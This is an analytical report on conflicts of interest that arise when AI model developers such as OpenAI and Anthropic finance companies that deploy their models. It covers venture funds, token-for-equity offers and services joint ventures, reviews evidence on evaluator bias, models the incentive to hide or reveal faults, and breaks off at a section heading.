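# Conflicts of interest when AI model developers finance the companies that deploy their models

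## What the conflict is and which judgements it could affect

Many companies that sell AI products pay to use a model that another company trained. The developer is the company that trains the model and supplies it to others, and the deployer is the company that builds a product on it and offers that product to users. Some developers also hold a stake in their deployers, meaning a share of ownership or a right to one later, either directly or through an investment fund tied to the developer. A portfolio company is a deployer in which a developer or its fund holds a stake.

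A developer that holds a stake in a company deploying its models can have a conflict of interest. It may have to judge how safe the company's product is, whether to report a failure, or whether to cut off the company's access to its models, and each decision can affect the value of its stake. There is very little direct evidence on whether this financial interest actually changes the developer's judgements.

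### Harvey and OpenAI

Harvey, for example, uses large language models (AI systems that read and write text) to help law firms with research, contracts and drafting (Fortune, 2025). In products of this kind, a lawyer types a question, the deployer's software adds relevant documents and instructions, and a model on the developer's computers writes the answer. The developer typically charges the deployer by the amount of text the model reads and writes. The law firm pays the deployer and may never deal with the developer.

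OpenAI has been both a supplier to Harvey and, through its Startup Fund, an investor in it. Harvey stated on a recruiting page that its first funding, in August 2022, came from the fund and some individual investors. The fund also invested in the round that Fortune covered in February 2025. Between those two rounds, OpenAI and Harvey worked together on a custom model for case law, according to *Harvey*, a customer story on OpenAI's website.

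Harvey has since grown and now has other models to choose from. Stanciuc (2026), in *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*, reports more than 3,000 customer organisations, up from 1,300 in March 2026. Harvey has also released its own legal model, made by further training Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For each task, Harvey picks the cheapest adequate model. So a model developer that holds shares in Harvey now owns part of a product that may run on a competitor's model.

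### Conflict, distortion and misconduct

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where drug companies have financial ties to many of the doctors and researchers who judge their drugs. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993), analysed the problem in terms of a primary interest and a secondary one. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine drew on Thompson's work in 2009. Its chapter, the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest.

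The primary interest is the purpose of the professional activity, such as the welfare of patients or the soundness of research. The secondary interest is usually money, though it can also be promotion, fame or a favour to a friend. A secondary interest is normally not wrong in itself. Rules focus on money mostly because it is easier to measure than ambition. In the Harvey case, the primary interest would be an accurate account of how safe a model is for legal work, and the secondary interest would be the value of the shares.

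This idea fits a developer less obviously than a doctor, because doctors accept that the patient comes first, while a developer is a business with shareholders. But a developer that publishes a safety evaluation for others to rely on, or promises to report failures, has taken on much the same kind of duty, and Thompson's later work applies the idea to institutions as well as individuals. The idea fits less well when a developer is only deciding what to charge, because nobody relies on it to be impartial about its prices.

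A conflict of interest exists whether or not it affects anyone's judgement. If OpenAI tests a model for its tendency to invent court cases while the fund holds Harvey shares, the conflict exists before the first test runs. If the testers then choose easier questions because a bad result would hurt Harvey, the conflict has distorted their judgement. Hiding a known failure from customers would be misconduct. The Institute of Medicine committee linked distortion closely to misconduct, writing that once a financial interest has actually distorted a judgement, the problem becomes a different kind of offence, possibly malpractice or scientific misconduct. But the committee also cited research in which people did not notice the influence on them, so a tester can distort a result in good faith, and an investigation that finds no misconduct has not ruled out distortion. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and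 elaboration*, the current guidance on reporting randomised trials, keeps the committee's definition and stresses that a conflict is no sign of wrongdoing.

The committee gave three reasons to examine people's financial interests as well as their decisions, though people with a conflict often reply that only their decisions should be judged. Most of the people who depend on a decision cannot assess it, those who can may discover a problem only after the damage is done, and many decisions are close calls with good reasons on either side. A law firm choosing an AI assistant is in roughly this position. It can check whether a citation exists, but it cannot easily check how hard the developer looked for failures before release.

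Conflicts also vary in severity. In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, Thompson (2009) judges the likelihood of undue influence by the size of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the discretion of the person judging. He judges the seriousness of the possible harm by the value of the primary interest, how far the consequences spread, and whether anyone independent can review the decision. By these standards, the conflict created by a developer's stake in a deployer looks fairly severe, because the relationship lasts for years, the developer largely chooses its own tests, and one model may be used in a great many products. But stakes vary in size, and a small one in a minor customer may hardly matter to a large developer.

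### The three judgements and who makes them

The earliest judgement the conflict could affect is how safe a product is. Developers test their own models and publish the results, and deployers may test the finished product. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue that companies testing their own products design the tests to confirm that a system is ready to launch, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible. Their argument is about incentives and applies whether or not the developer has a financial stake in the deployer.

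Some outside testers have business ties of their own. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) points out that Scale AI, which supplies training data, ranks models from its own customers, including OpenAI and Cohere. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that Scale AI ran safety evaluations on other developers' models, but found no evidence of any for its own product, Donovan. For medical products, a regulator makes part of the judgement, but approval by the US Food and Drug Administration means that a product performs adequately for its intended use, not that it is safe for every group of patients.

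The conflict could also affect whether anyone reports a failure. An incident is an event in which an AI product caused harm or came close to it. The deployer will often hear of one first, since it has the users. The developer may learn of it from the deployer or from its own monitoring, and regulators or the public may learn of it from either company, a journalist or a lawsuit. Williams and Scurrell cite the Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical report, for 149 documented incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They consider these severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires reports only above high thresholds. Some incidents may also go unreported because companies do not notice them. According to figures in the same paper, fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they use, and only 9% of small firms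 do. A count of missing reports would therefore not distinguish incidents that companies concealed from those they never noticed.

The remaining judgement is the deployment decision, which covers whether to release a model or product, who gets access and on what terms, and when to withdraw it. The developer makes this decision for the model and the deployer makes it for the product. Regulators have a say in some fields, such as medical devices, but outsiders have had much less say over general-purpose models. Williams and Scurrell describe how, in mid-2026, models that could find large numbers of unknown software flaws were released, suspended and re-released with no independent evaluator in a position to contest the decisions. A stake could matter most when a portfolio company breaks the developer's rules, because cutting off the company's access would also lower the value of the developer's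 shares in it.

### What ownership adds to fees

A developer earns fees from any deployer that uses its model, whether or not it owns shares in that deployer. If OpenAI concluded that its models were unfit for legal work, it would lose fees from every legal product that runs on them. The effect of a stake is therefore whatever owning shares adds to the influence of those fees. Evidence that developers judge their own models leniently would not show whether a stake has any such effect.

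Fees can push a developer towards safety as well as leniency. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) sets out an economic model in which deployers bear costs when an AI model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. The developer invests in safety in order to charge higher access fees, and competition among deployers generally raises that investment. The developer has this incentive even if it owns no shares in any deployer. But the incentive depends on deployers bearing the cost of harm. Where users bear it instead, their losses do not affect the fee.

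Shares differ from fees because their value depends on expected future business. The National Academies chapter gives the example of a small biotechnology company whose shares may rise steeply or become worthless on the result of one clinical trial. Harvey is no longer small, but the value of its shares also depends on expectations. Stanciuc puts its $15.6 billion valuation at about 39 times annual recurring revenue, so most of what an investor pays for is business that Harvey has yet to win. One per cent of Harvey was worth about $7 million at the $715 million valuation given in OpenAI's customer story and is worth $156 million now, though a holder's percentage would have shrunk as Harvey issued new shares. If Harvey lost a few customers because of a bad safety finding, its model supplier would lose the fees from those customers' use. A shareholder would lose much more if the finding also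 lowered investors' expectations for the next ten years. The fees could still be the larger interest if the developer held a small stake in a company that used its model very heavily.

Ownership also changes which failures a developer would rather not see exposed. Suppose Harvey gives a client disastrous advice on a task it had sent to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. If the story gets out, a developer that owns part of Harvey loses whichever model was at fault, while one that only competes with Moonshot AI for Harvey's business loses nothing and might even gain. A stake also gives a developer reason to favour one customer over that customer's rivals, whereas fees give it reason to be lenient with every large customer. However, an owner also has reason to want faults found and fixed early, before they do lasting damage to the company. Theory alone does not clearly show which effect is stronger.

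### The state of the direct evidence

Searches of research preprints and the medical literature found no study that measures how a developer's stake affects any of the three judgements. Such a study may exist, since the searches did not cover economics journals or the press. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a November 2026 paper on outside bodies that would check AI systems, still lists when, why and how evaluators are swayed as a question for further research.

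The closest measurements come from medical AI, where the financial tie is to the product's maker. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviews 545 studies that tested radiology products already on the market, and records which studies gave results separately by sex, age or ethnicity. This matters for safety because an average can hide poor performance in one group. One chest X-ray product caught 84% of cases overall, but women made up 47% of the patients, so its rate among women could, arithmetically, have been as low as 66%.

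Only 77 of the 545 studies reported both the size of such a subgroup and the product's performance in it. Sponsorship by the maker made no detectable difference to this reporting, with an odds ratio of 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 1.92), where 1 means no difference. For authors with direct ties to the maker, the odds ratio was 0.74 (0.44 to 1.23). These intervals are wide enough to include a sizeable effect in either direction. The study also grouped share ownership with salaries and other payments, and it measured whether results were reported, not whether they were favourable.

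Studies of software that detects broken bones offer a little evidence on whether industry funding leads to flattering results. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024) compared four industry-funded studies with eleven others. The software found 94% of fractures in the funded studies and 89% in the rest, but it correctly cleared 86% of the images without a fracture in the funded studies, against 90% in the rest. The paper did not test these differences statistically. Finding more fractures while raising more false alarms could simply mean that the software in the funded studies flagged fractures more readily, so this is weak support for bias at best. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* describes a more suspicious pattern in tools that detect strokes, where the most favourable claims about newer functions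 often come from manufacturers' own briefs and pilot studies. This observation about the literature is not based on a controlled comparison.

*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that, of 131 studies of AI devices that read images of the eye, only 38% were independent of the manufacturer. Manufacturer involvement on this scale creates many conflicts of interest in the Institute of Medicine's sense, but the figure does not show how much, if at all, those conflicts distorted the research.

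Bansal and Maini simulated two companies that both supply training data and rank models, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of the companies' staff. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a third model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies on 805 new queries. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 60.9% of the time, whereas GPT-4o preferred that same copy only 49.3% of the time. The simulation involved no financial stake, so familiarity alone can bias an evaluation. This makes the effect of a financial stake harder to isolate, since a developer that invests in a deployer has often worked closely with it too.

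*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated a market in which companies can influence the evaluator that scores them. When language models made the decisions, one simulated provider gained about eight percentage points of market share on average while putting slightly less of its effort into safety. These results show what could happen under the simulation's assumptions, and the simulation included no developer that owns a deployer.

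Research on who funds AI science has rarely measured whether funded papers judge products more favourably. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, instead counts citations and finds that industry-funded papers are cited more and are more insular. Undisclosed funding also makes bias harder to measure. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) counted more than a thousand people whom Meta's research blog names as recipients of its funding or fellowships, but found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge the company. The comparison is rough because it sets people against papers. Still, if funded authors don't disclose their funding, their papers are counted as unfunded, which shrinks any real difference between the two groups.

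*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language technology, uses drug trials and nutrition science to explain why such conflicts matter. It draws on medicine because the field has large collections of trials that state who paid, which authors had ties, and whether the result favoured the sponsor's product. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, for instance, compared 303 trials funded only by industry with 106 that had mixed funding. No similar collection exists for the companies that model developers finance. Tests of AI products differ from one company to the next, and companies have often replaced the tested version by the time a study of it appears.

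Finance offers a different parallel, in which companies judge other companies. Before 2008, credit-rating agencies took their fees from the issuers whose bonds they rated, and audit firms still take theirs from the companies they audit. US securities rules specify which financial, employment and business relationships impair an auditor's independence, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites those rules in discussing who should evaluate AI developers. But raters and auditors depend mainly on fees, so their record is better evidence of how paying customers influence judgement than of how owning shares does. They also don't make what they assess, whereas a developer that tests a portfolio company's product is often also testing its own model.

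## How developers acquire stakes in deployers

A developer can acquire a stake in a deployer by investing through a venture fund, accepting shares as payment for the use of its models, or setting up a new company with outside investors. How much the developer stands to gain or lose depends largely on who supplies the money, which varies from deal to deal. Deals also differ in how much information the developer gets about the deployer and what powers it has over the deployer. A few arrangements, such as Google's licensing and hiring deal with Character.AI, fit none of these forms. A developer's executives also sometimes hold shares in deployers personally.

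### Venture funds

A venture fund buys shares in start-ups and hopes to sell them later at a profit. Outside investors, called limited partners, supply most of the money. A general partner picks the companies and usually keeps about a fifth of the profits. Many large companies have a venture arm that invests the parent company's own money, so the parent bears the loss if the start-ups fail.

The OpenAI Startup Fund resembled a venture arm of this kind, but OpenAI put none of its own money into it. The fund raised $175 million from partners of OpenAI such as Microsoft, according to a Reuters story on NDTV. It raised another $114 million through five special-purpose vehicles, according to the TechCrunch article *OpenAI's startup empire*. Each vehicle is a separate pool of money for one opportunity, which lets a fund put more into a promising company than its main pool allows.

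Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund until March 2024. Reuters reported in *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024) that he had raised the money from the limited partners and made the investment decisions. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and said that Altman had no financial interest in the fund. Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund since 2021, then took control. So for more than two years, OpenAI's chief executive also decided which of its customers received the fund's money.

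OpenAI's own gain when one of these companies does well is less clear. Suppose the fund makes a $100 million profit on a start-up and divides it in the usual way, with about $80 million going to the limited partners and $20 million to the general partner. OpenAI is not a limited partner, so it benefits only if it has some claim on the general partner's income. The first fund may therefore give OpenAI a much weaker financial interest in Harvey than the fund's name suggests. Microsoft's interest is clearer because it has invested in both the fund and OpenAI.

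OpenAI can still benefit from the fund through the fees that start-ups pay to use its models. The Information reported that the fund offered start-ups perks and early access to OpenAI's technology to win deals. These offers could tie the start-ups to OpenAI's models. A start-up that builds its product around a model before competitors can use it gets a head start, but it may later find switching expensive. A developer could get much of the same benefit by offering early access without investing.

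The fund's holdings vary widely in how much harm a bad product could do. The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund* lists Harvey, the code editor Cursor, the language-learning app Speak and Ambience Healthcare, whose software drafts doctors' notes from their conversations with patients. A wrong dose in a medical note could injure someone, while a poor language lesson would mostly waste the learner's time. The same article puts the fund's gross assets at more than $325 million in April 2024.

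OpenAI may now be investing its own money too. In August 2026 it was reportedly the sole investor in a second fund of $400 million and was looking for an experienced venture capitalist to lead it. These details are less certain than the facts about the first fund, because they come from Everything Startups' *OpenAI Startup Fund*, an investor directory entry that relays earlier reports. If they are right, OpenAI would keep at least $80 million of the $100 million profit in the example above, and it would also bear the losses. The second fund would then create the direct conflict that the first one may largely have avoided.

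The Anthology Fund, which Anthropic and the venture firm Menlo Ventures announced in 2024, invests $100 million of Menlo's money, while Anthropic contributes model credits and advice. Menlo had already invested in Anthropic, so it has a stake in both the supplier and its customers. Google's AI Futures Fund, announced in 2025, offers start-ups early access to Google's models, help from its staff and cloud credits. Google also invests directly in some of these start-ups, but a start-up can take part without Google owning a stake in it.

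A venture investor usually receives regular financial accounts from the company it funds and sometimes takes a seat on its board. A developer that invests in a deployer also knows, as its supplier, how heavily the deployer uses the developer's models. With both kinds of information, the developer could notice trouble at the deployer well before the deployer's customers do, which is useful for safety if the developer acts on it.

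### Model credits in exchange for shares

In May 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman offered every start-up in the class then at Y Combinator $2 million worth of OpenAI tokens in exchange for shares. Y Combinator invests in new companies and trains them in groups. Tokens are the units of text by which developers price the use of their models. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman makes 'mic drop' offer to every Y Combinator startup* (2026) reports about 169 companies in the class. If all of them accepted, OpenAI would provide about $338 million in tokens.

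Y Combinator's Jared Friedman told TechCrunch that the contract would be an "uncapped SAFE". A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, gives an investor the right to receive shares when the company next sells shares at a set price, so the start-ups would not give up a fixed percentage straight away. Many SAFEs cap the valuation at which the investor's money converts into shares. An uncapped SAFE does not, so the investor pays the same price per share as the new investors, unless the contract includes a discount.

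The percentage follows from the company's valuation after the new money has come in, known as the post-money valuation. This is the price per share multiplied by the total number of shares after the round. OpenAI receives $2 million divided by the price per share, so its percentage is:

OpenAI's percentage = $2 million ÷ post-money valuation × 100

Suppose a start-up has 10 million shares after the round and a post-money valuation of $100 million. Each share costs $10, so OpenAI receives 200,000 shares, or 2% of the company, for $2 million in tokens. The same tokens buy 0.2% at a valuation of $1 billion and 10% at $20 million. Briefs' *Sam Altman Just Offered Every YC Startup $2 Million In OpenAI Tokens* (2026) gives the same 2% estimate for a $100 million company, and notes that the terms were unconfirmed. A discount would raise these percentages. With 20% off, OpenAI would pay $8 a share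 in the first example and own about 2.5%.

If there is no discount, the shares are worth $2 million on the day of conversion, whatever the valuation. OpenAI therefore gains nothing from a high price in that first round, and a low price would give it a larger percentage of the company. But it needs the round to happen, because a start-up that never raises more money may never issue it any shares. After conversion, OpenAI gains or loses with the share price like any other shareholder. If a later round sells new investors 20% of the company, a 2% holding falls to 1.6%.

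Paying in tokens is cheaper for OpenAI than paying in cash. As a hypothetical illustration, if running the models costs OpenAI half of what it charges, $2 million in tokens costs it $1 million, and tokens that a start-up never uses cost it almost nothing. The start-up can't use tokens to pay salaries or rent, or to buy a competitor's model. It might still reasonably accept them, because a company that expects to spend $2 million on OpenAI's models would otherwise have to raise that money from someone else.

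A SAFE usually carries no vote or board seat before it converts. At first, then, OpenAI would have little formal control over these companies, and any influence would come mainly from being their supplier. Each holding would also be small compared with a large investment in a company like Harvey. But because the offer covered a whole class, OpenAI could end up with shares in many companies at once, including some that compete with each other.

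### Service companies

In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced new companies that build AI systems for businesses. Each new company has private equity firms among its main investors. These firms buy whole businesses, try to make them more profitable and resell them, so they can introduce the new companies to many potential customers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026) describes the firms' holdings as a built-in distribution channel, especially for reaching midsized businesses that lack the expertise to deploy AI themselves.

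**The OpenAI Deployment Company**

OpenAI (2026) announced that it would control and own a majority of the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo. DeployCo started with more than $4 billion of investment and 19 partners, led by the private equity firm TPG. Its engineers work inside customers' businesses, connecting OpenAI's models to the customers' data and tools. OpenAI also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 such engineers, whose customers include Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. OpenAI describes DeployCo as both a standalone business unit and an extension of OpenAI.

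OpenAI reportedly put much less cash into DeployCo than the outside investors did. Quartz (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI would invest $500 million initially, with an option to add $1 billion later, and would hold shares with extra votes to preserve its control. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion*, the parties valued DeployCo at $10 billion before the $4 billion investment. At that valuation, $4 billion would buy about 29% of the company in ordinary shares. OpenAI seems to have received most of its stake in exchange for its models, staff and name.

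Axios reported that the outside investors also have a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and a cap on their profits. OpenAI's announcement mentions neither. Quartz and The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) both report that the 17.5% is annual and applies for five years. Private Equity Wire instead calls it a "targeted minimum annual return".

To meet the guarantee after five years, the investors' $4 billion has to grow to about $9 billion if the return compounds (4 × 1.175⁵), or $7.5 billion if it doesn't. If the investors' part of DeployCo is worth only $6 billion by then, and OpenAI has promised to cover the shortfall itself, OpenAI would owe them roughly $3 billion with compounding or $1.5 billion without. The guarantee could also mean only that the outside investors get paid first out of DeployCo's own profits. A bad result would then reduce what OpenAI receives,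 but OpenAI would not have to pay in more.

Either version makes OpenAI more exposed to DeployCo's results than an ordinary shareholder with the same percentage stake. OpenAI takes the losses first, and because the investors' profits are capped, it also keeps most of the gains if DeployCo does extremely well. This interest is much larger and more direct than any OpenAI is likely to have through its first venture fund.

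During the negotiations, OpenAI also offered private equity firms early access to its new models, according to a Reuters report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI lures private equity firms with guaranteed returns in race against Anthropic*. The consultancies Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey also invested in DeployCo, so clients who ask them which developer's models to use will now be asking a part-owner of the company. Axios suggests the consultancies may also learn more about OpenAI's plans and share this with clients.

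**Ode, Anthropic's services company**

Anthropic founded its services company with the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. The company launched in July under the name Ode (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*). It has about $1.5 billion in committed capital, according to the Wall Street Journal (cited in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*).

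Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman are each investing around $300 million in the joint venture Ode, and Goldman Sachs is investing $150 million, according to *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* (Small, 2026). That leaves about $450 million of the $1.5 billion for the other investors. If every dollar bought the same number of shares, Anthropic would own about 20% of Ode. Its share could be higher because it also contributes staff and expertise. Neither of Anthropic's announcements gives its percentage stake, identifies who controls the votes or mentions a guaranteed return.

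Anthropic is closely involved in Ode's work, whatever the size of its stake. In a joint press release with the founding investors, Anthropic (2026) called the firm a standalone entity but said that Anthropic's engineers would work inside its team and the firm would coordinate closely with Anthropic's research and product teams. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a group of medical practices, where the engineers would build tools for tasks such as documentation and medical coding. If one of those tools made errors, Anthropic's staff might be among the first to find out, and they might also have helped to build it.

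Ode bought the start-up Fractional AI in May and Casper Studios, another AI services firm, in August, as Millward (2026) reports in *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*. By late August it had about 160 senior engineers and planned to sell to many customers besides the companies that private equity firms own, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Parekh summarised in *AI* (2026).

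How Ode charges its customers also affects Anthropic's interest as an owner. In November, The Information's *Anthropic's PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* described Ode's effort to link its pay to results. Fewer than 10% of customers pay performance bonuses so far, and most pay a fixed fee, according to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), an AI-written news summary in French. A bonus gives Ode a reason to make its systems work well, but also a reason to prefer a flattering measure of success. For example, if a bonus depended only on how fast an AI agent handled cases, Ode would earn more from a faster agent even if it made more mistakes.

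Customers usually own the software that Ode builds for them and can resell it without paying royalties. LogicGate, which sells risk and compliance software, paid Ode a fixed fee of a few million dollars for an agent that helps it set up new clients. The agent cut setup time from 120 days to 90 or fewer, and LogicGate now sells it to other companies. Those buyers deal with LogicGate, in which Anthropic has no known stake, and may not realise that a company part-owned by Anthropic built the product. A register of Anthropic's shareholdings would include Ode but not products like this one.

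Anthropic has since begun a similar project in Europe. *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an October Financial Times report that Anthropic and the private equity firm Hg are setting up a consultancy with hubs in London and Berlin.

**Investors who own the customers**

Private equity firms in these ventures can be on both sides of a sale. Blackstone owns part of Ode and also owns businesses that Ode hopes to serve. If managers at one of those businesses doubt that Ode's system is safe, they have to raise the problem with an owner that profits from the sale, which could make them a weaker check on quality than independent customers. But Blackstone also loses money if a faulty system damages a business it owns, and its stake in that business will often be worth far more than its profit from one Ode contract. It therefore has good reason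 to want the system to work, though perhaps less reason to publicise a failure. OpenAI's partners, which sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, are in a similar position.

### The deals compared

The missing terms make it hard to say how large a developer's financial interest is in any particular deployer. The most obvious gap is the percentage stakes, but these alone would be misleading for DeployCo, where the guarantee and the cap on profits matter at least as much. For the first OpenAI fund, it would be more useful to know who receives the general partner's share of the profits.

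| Deal | Who pays | What the developer receives | Information and control | Terms that remain unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Startup Fund, first fund | Microsoft and other outside partners: $175 million, plus $114 million through special-purpose vehicles | Closer ties to start-ups; any share of profits is uncertain | Altman chose investments until 2024; Hathaway then took control | Size of each holding; who receives the general partner's profits |
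| OpenAI's second fund (reported) | OpenAI: $400 million | Most of the profits and all of the losses | OpenAI was seeking someone to lead it | Most terms, including which companies it will back |
| Anthology Fund | Menlo Ventures: $100 million; Anthropic adds credits and advice | Customers for its models | Start-ups work with Anthropic | Whether Anthropic shares in any profits |
| Google's AI Futures Fund | Google | Shares in some of the start-ups | Early access to models and help from Google's staff | Size of the holdings |
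| OpenAI's Y Combinator offer | OpenAI: $2 million in tokens per start-up | Shares at the next priced round: 2% at a $100 million valuation, 0.2% at $1 billion | Usually no vote before conversion | Any discount; how many start-ups accepted |
| OpenAI Deployment Company | Outside investors: about $4 billion; OpenAI: reportedly $500 million, with an option on $1 billion more | A majority of the company | OpenAI has control and reportedly extra votes | Exact percentage; who covers the 17.5% yearly return; level of the profit cap |
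| Ode | Anthropic: about $300 million of $1.5 billion; the other investors supply the rest | A share of unknown size, perhaps 20% or more | Anthropic's engineers work inside the team | Percentages and voting rights |
| Anthropic and Hg's consultancy (reported) | Anthropic and Hg are setting it up | Unknown | Hubs in London and Berlin | Investment, ownership and control |

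## What a stake changes in the developer's incentives

Suppose a developer learns that its model sometimes invents drug doses in medical notes drafted for doctors by software from a company it has invested in. Telling the company's customers may cost the developer money, and so may keeping quiet. Comparing the two costs shows when a stake encourages a developer to hide a fault and when it encourages disclosure. The comparison treats the developer as a single decision-maker that cares only about money. In real companies, the consciences of staff and the duties of lawyers also affect decisions, so the comparison gives only a rough measure of one incentive and can't predict what a company will do.

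### The cost of revealing a fault and the cost of hiding it

Revealing the fault lowers the deployer's value, and the developer bears part of that loss through its shares. The developer also loses some fees because doctors use the product less, and its model may get a worse reputation among other customers.

Cost of revealing = (share owned × deployer's value × fall in value) + lost fees and reputation

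If the developer keeps quiet, a journalist, a regulator or a patient's lawyer may find out anyway. The developer would then face fines and damages as well as lost fees and reputation, and would probably be worse off than if it had owned up. The deployer would also lose value, and the developer would again bear its share of that loss.

Cost of hiding = (chance of discovery × penalty) + (share owned × deployer's value × expected later fall in value)

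The expected later fall in the deployer's value is the fall that exposure would cause, multiplied by the chance of exposure. If exposure would cut the value by 30% and there is a 20% chance of exposure, the expected later fall is 6%.

The share owned appears in both costs. Subtracting the second cost from the first gives the part of the difference that comes from the stake:

Push towards hiding = share owned × deployer's value × (fall in value now − expected later fall)

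A negative result means that the stake increases the developer's incentive to reveal the fault. Fees, reputation and the penalty do not affect this result, because the developer faces them whether or not it owns shares. They still affect its decision about whether to reveal the fault, and a large enough penalty will outweigh any incentive from the stake.

A larger stake in the deployer strengthens the developer's incentive to disclose or hide a fault, but doesn't change which of the two it favours. That depends on whether disclosing the fault now would hurt the deployer more than the risk of exposure later. If disclosure would reduce the deployer's value by 10% and exposure would reduce it by 30%, the expected losses are equal when the chance of discovery is one in three. Ownership favours hiding the fault when discovery is less likely than that, and telling customers and fixing the fault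 before it does more damage when discovery is more likely.

All this assumes the developer still holds its shares when the fault is exposed. A developer that expects to sell next year loses nothing if the share price falls the year after, so its stake gives it an incentive to hide the fault almost regardless of the chance of discovery (though selling shares while concealing a serious fault may be illegal).

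### A small stake and a large one

A developer that owns 2% of a $100 million start-up has a stake worth $2 million. If revealing a fault lowers the start-up's value by 10%, the developer loses $200,000 on its shares.

The OpenAI Deployment Company is at the other extreme, worth $14 billion after the new investment, according to Axios. If OpenAI's majority stake were 60%, a 10% fall in the company's value would cost OpenAI $840 million, 4,200 times the loss in the previous example. The guarantee to outside investors could increase that loss.

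The table shows the incentive each stake creates at different chances of discovery, again assuming a 10% fall if the developer reveals the fault and a 30% fall if someone else exposes it.

| Chance of discovery | Expected later fall | 2% of a $100 million start-up | 60% of a $14 billion company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | $140,000 towards hiding | $588 million towards hiding |
| 20% | 6% | $80,000 towards hiding | $336 million towards hiding |
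| One in three | 10% | No push | No push |
| 50% | 15% | $100,000 towards revealing | $420 million towards revealing |

At a 20% chance of discovery, an extra penalty of $400,000 would cancel the incentive from the small stake, while the large stake would require an extra $1.68 billion. Ordinary fines and lawsuits could therefore easily deter a minor shareholder from dishonesty and still be far too small to deter a majority owner.

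The small stake also looks minor beside the developer's other interests. Suppose the start-up spends $1 million a year on the developer's models, half of it profit for the developer, and the bad news cuts that usage by a tenth for three years. The developer loses $150,000 in profit on fees and $200,000 on its shares. The stake more than doubles what the developer loses by being honest, but neither sum should matter much to a company that could offer a single class of start-ups about $338 million in tokens.

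But small stakes can add up, because many deployers use the same model. If OpenAI ended up with 2% of each of the roughly 169 companies in that Y Combinator class, and each was worth $100 million, a fault that cut every company's value by 10% would cost OpenAI about $34 million. Ordinary investors spread money across many companies so that one company's bad luck matters less, but this protects a developer less because a fault in its own model can hurt all of them at once.

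The calculation changes slightly for a SAFE that has not yet turned into shares, because its value depends on whether the start-up raises more money. If revealing a fault made the next funding round ten percentage points less likely, a right to $2 million of shares would lose about $200,000 in expected value, as in the first example.

Nobody has good figures for the chance of discovery, but it is probably low for many AI faults. A wrong dose in a note can look like the doctor's own mistake, and Williams and Scurrell's figures suggest that many organisations don't monitor their AI systems. An outsider would also have to learn that the developer knew about the fault. But several people at a developer usually know about a serious test result, and any of them could leak it.

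### Small sums and the people who decide

A loss that a developer would barely notice can matter a great deal to the person who manages the investment. Suppose a venture fund owned 1% of Harvey, worth about $156 million at the latest valuation, and a safety finding cut Harvey's valuation by 10%. The fund would lose $15.6 million. If its general partner keeps a fifth of the profits and the fund is in profit overall, the general partner would lose about $3.1 million. If two people split that share equally, each would lose about $1.6 million and have a strong personal reason to ask a colleague to soften the finding, even if the developer as a whole would rather know the truth.

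Employees who own shares in the developer bear only a small part of its losses. A tester with a thousandth of one per cent of OpenAI would bear $8,400 of an $840 million loss. Even a huge developer's stake in a deployer may therefore hardly affect a tester who is paid a salary and left alone, but a small one can be a big problem if the fund manager has influence over the testers. Managers can also give testers a personal interest in the deployer's success by linking their bonuses or promotions to it.

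Investment banks provide a well-documented example of such a link. Their analysts advise investors on which shares to buy, while another department earns fees from the companies that issue the shares. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) cites press reports that analysts who helped win this business could earn two to four times the bonuses of those who did not. It also quotes a Morgan Stanley memo, published by the Wall Street Journal in 1992, stating the policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". Such a policy gave analysts a reason to avoid criticising clients even if they owned no shares in them.

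### The case for ownership

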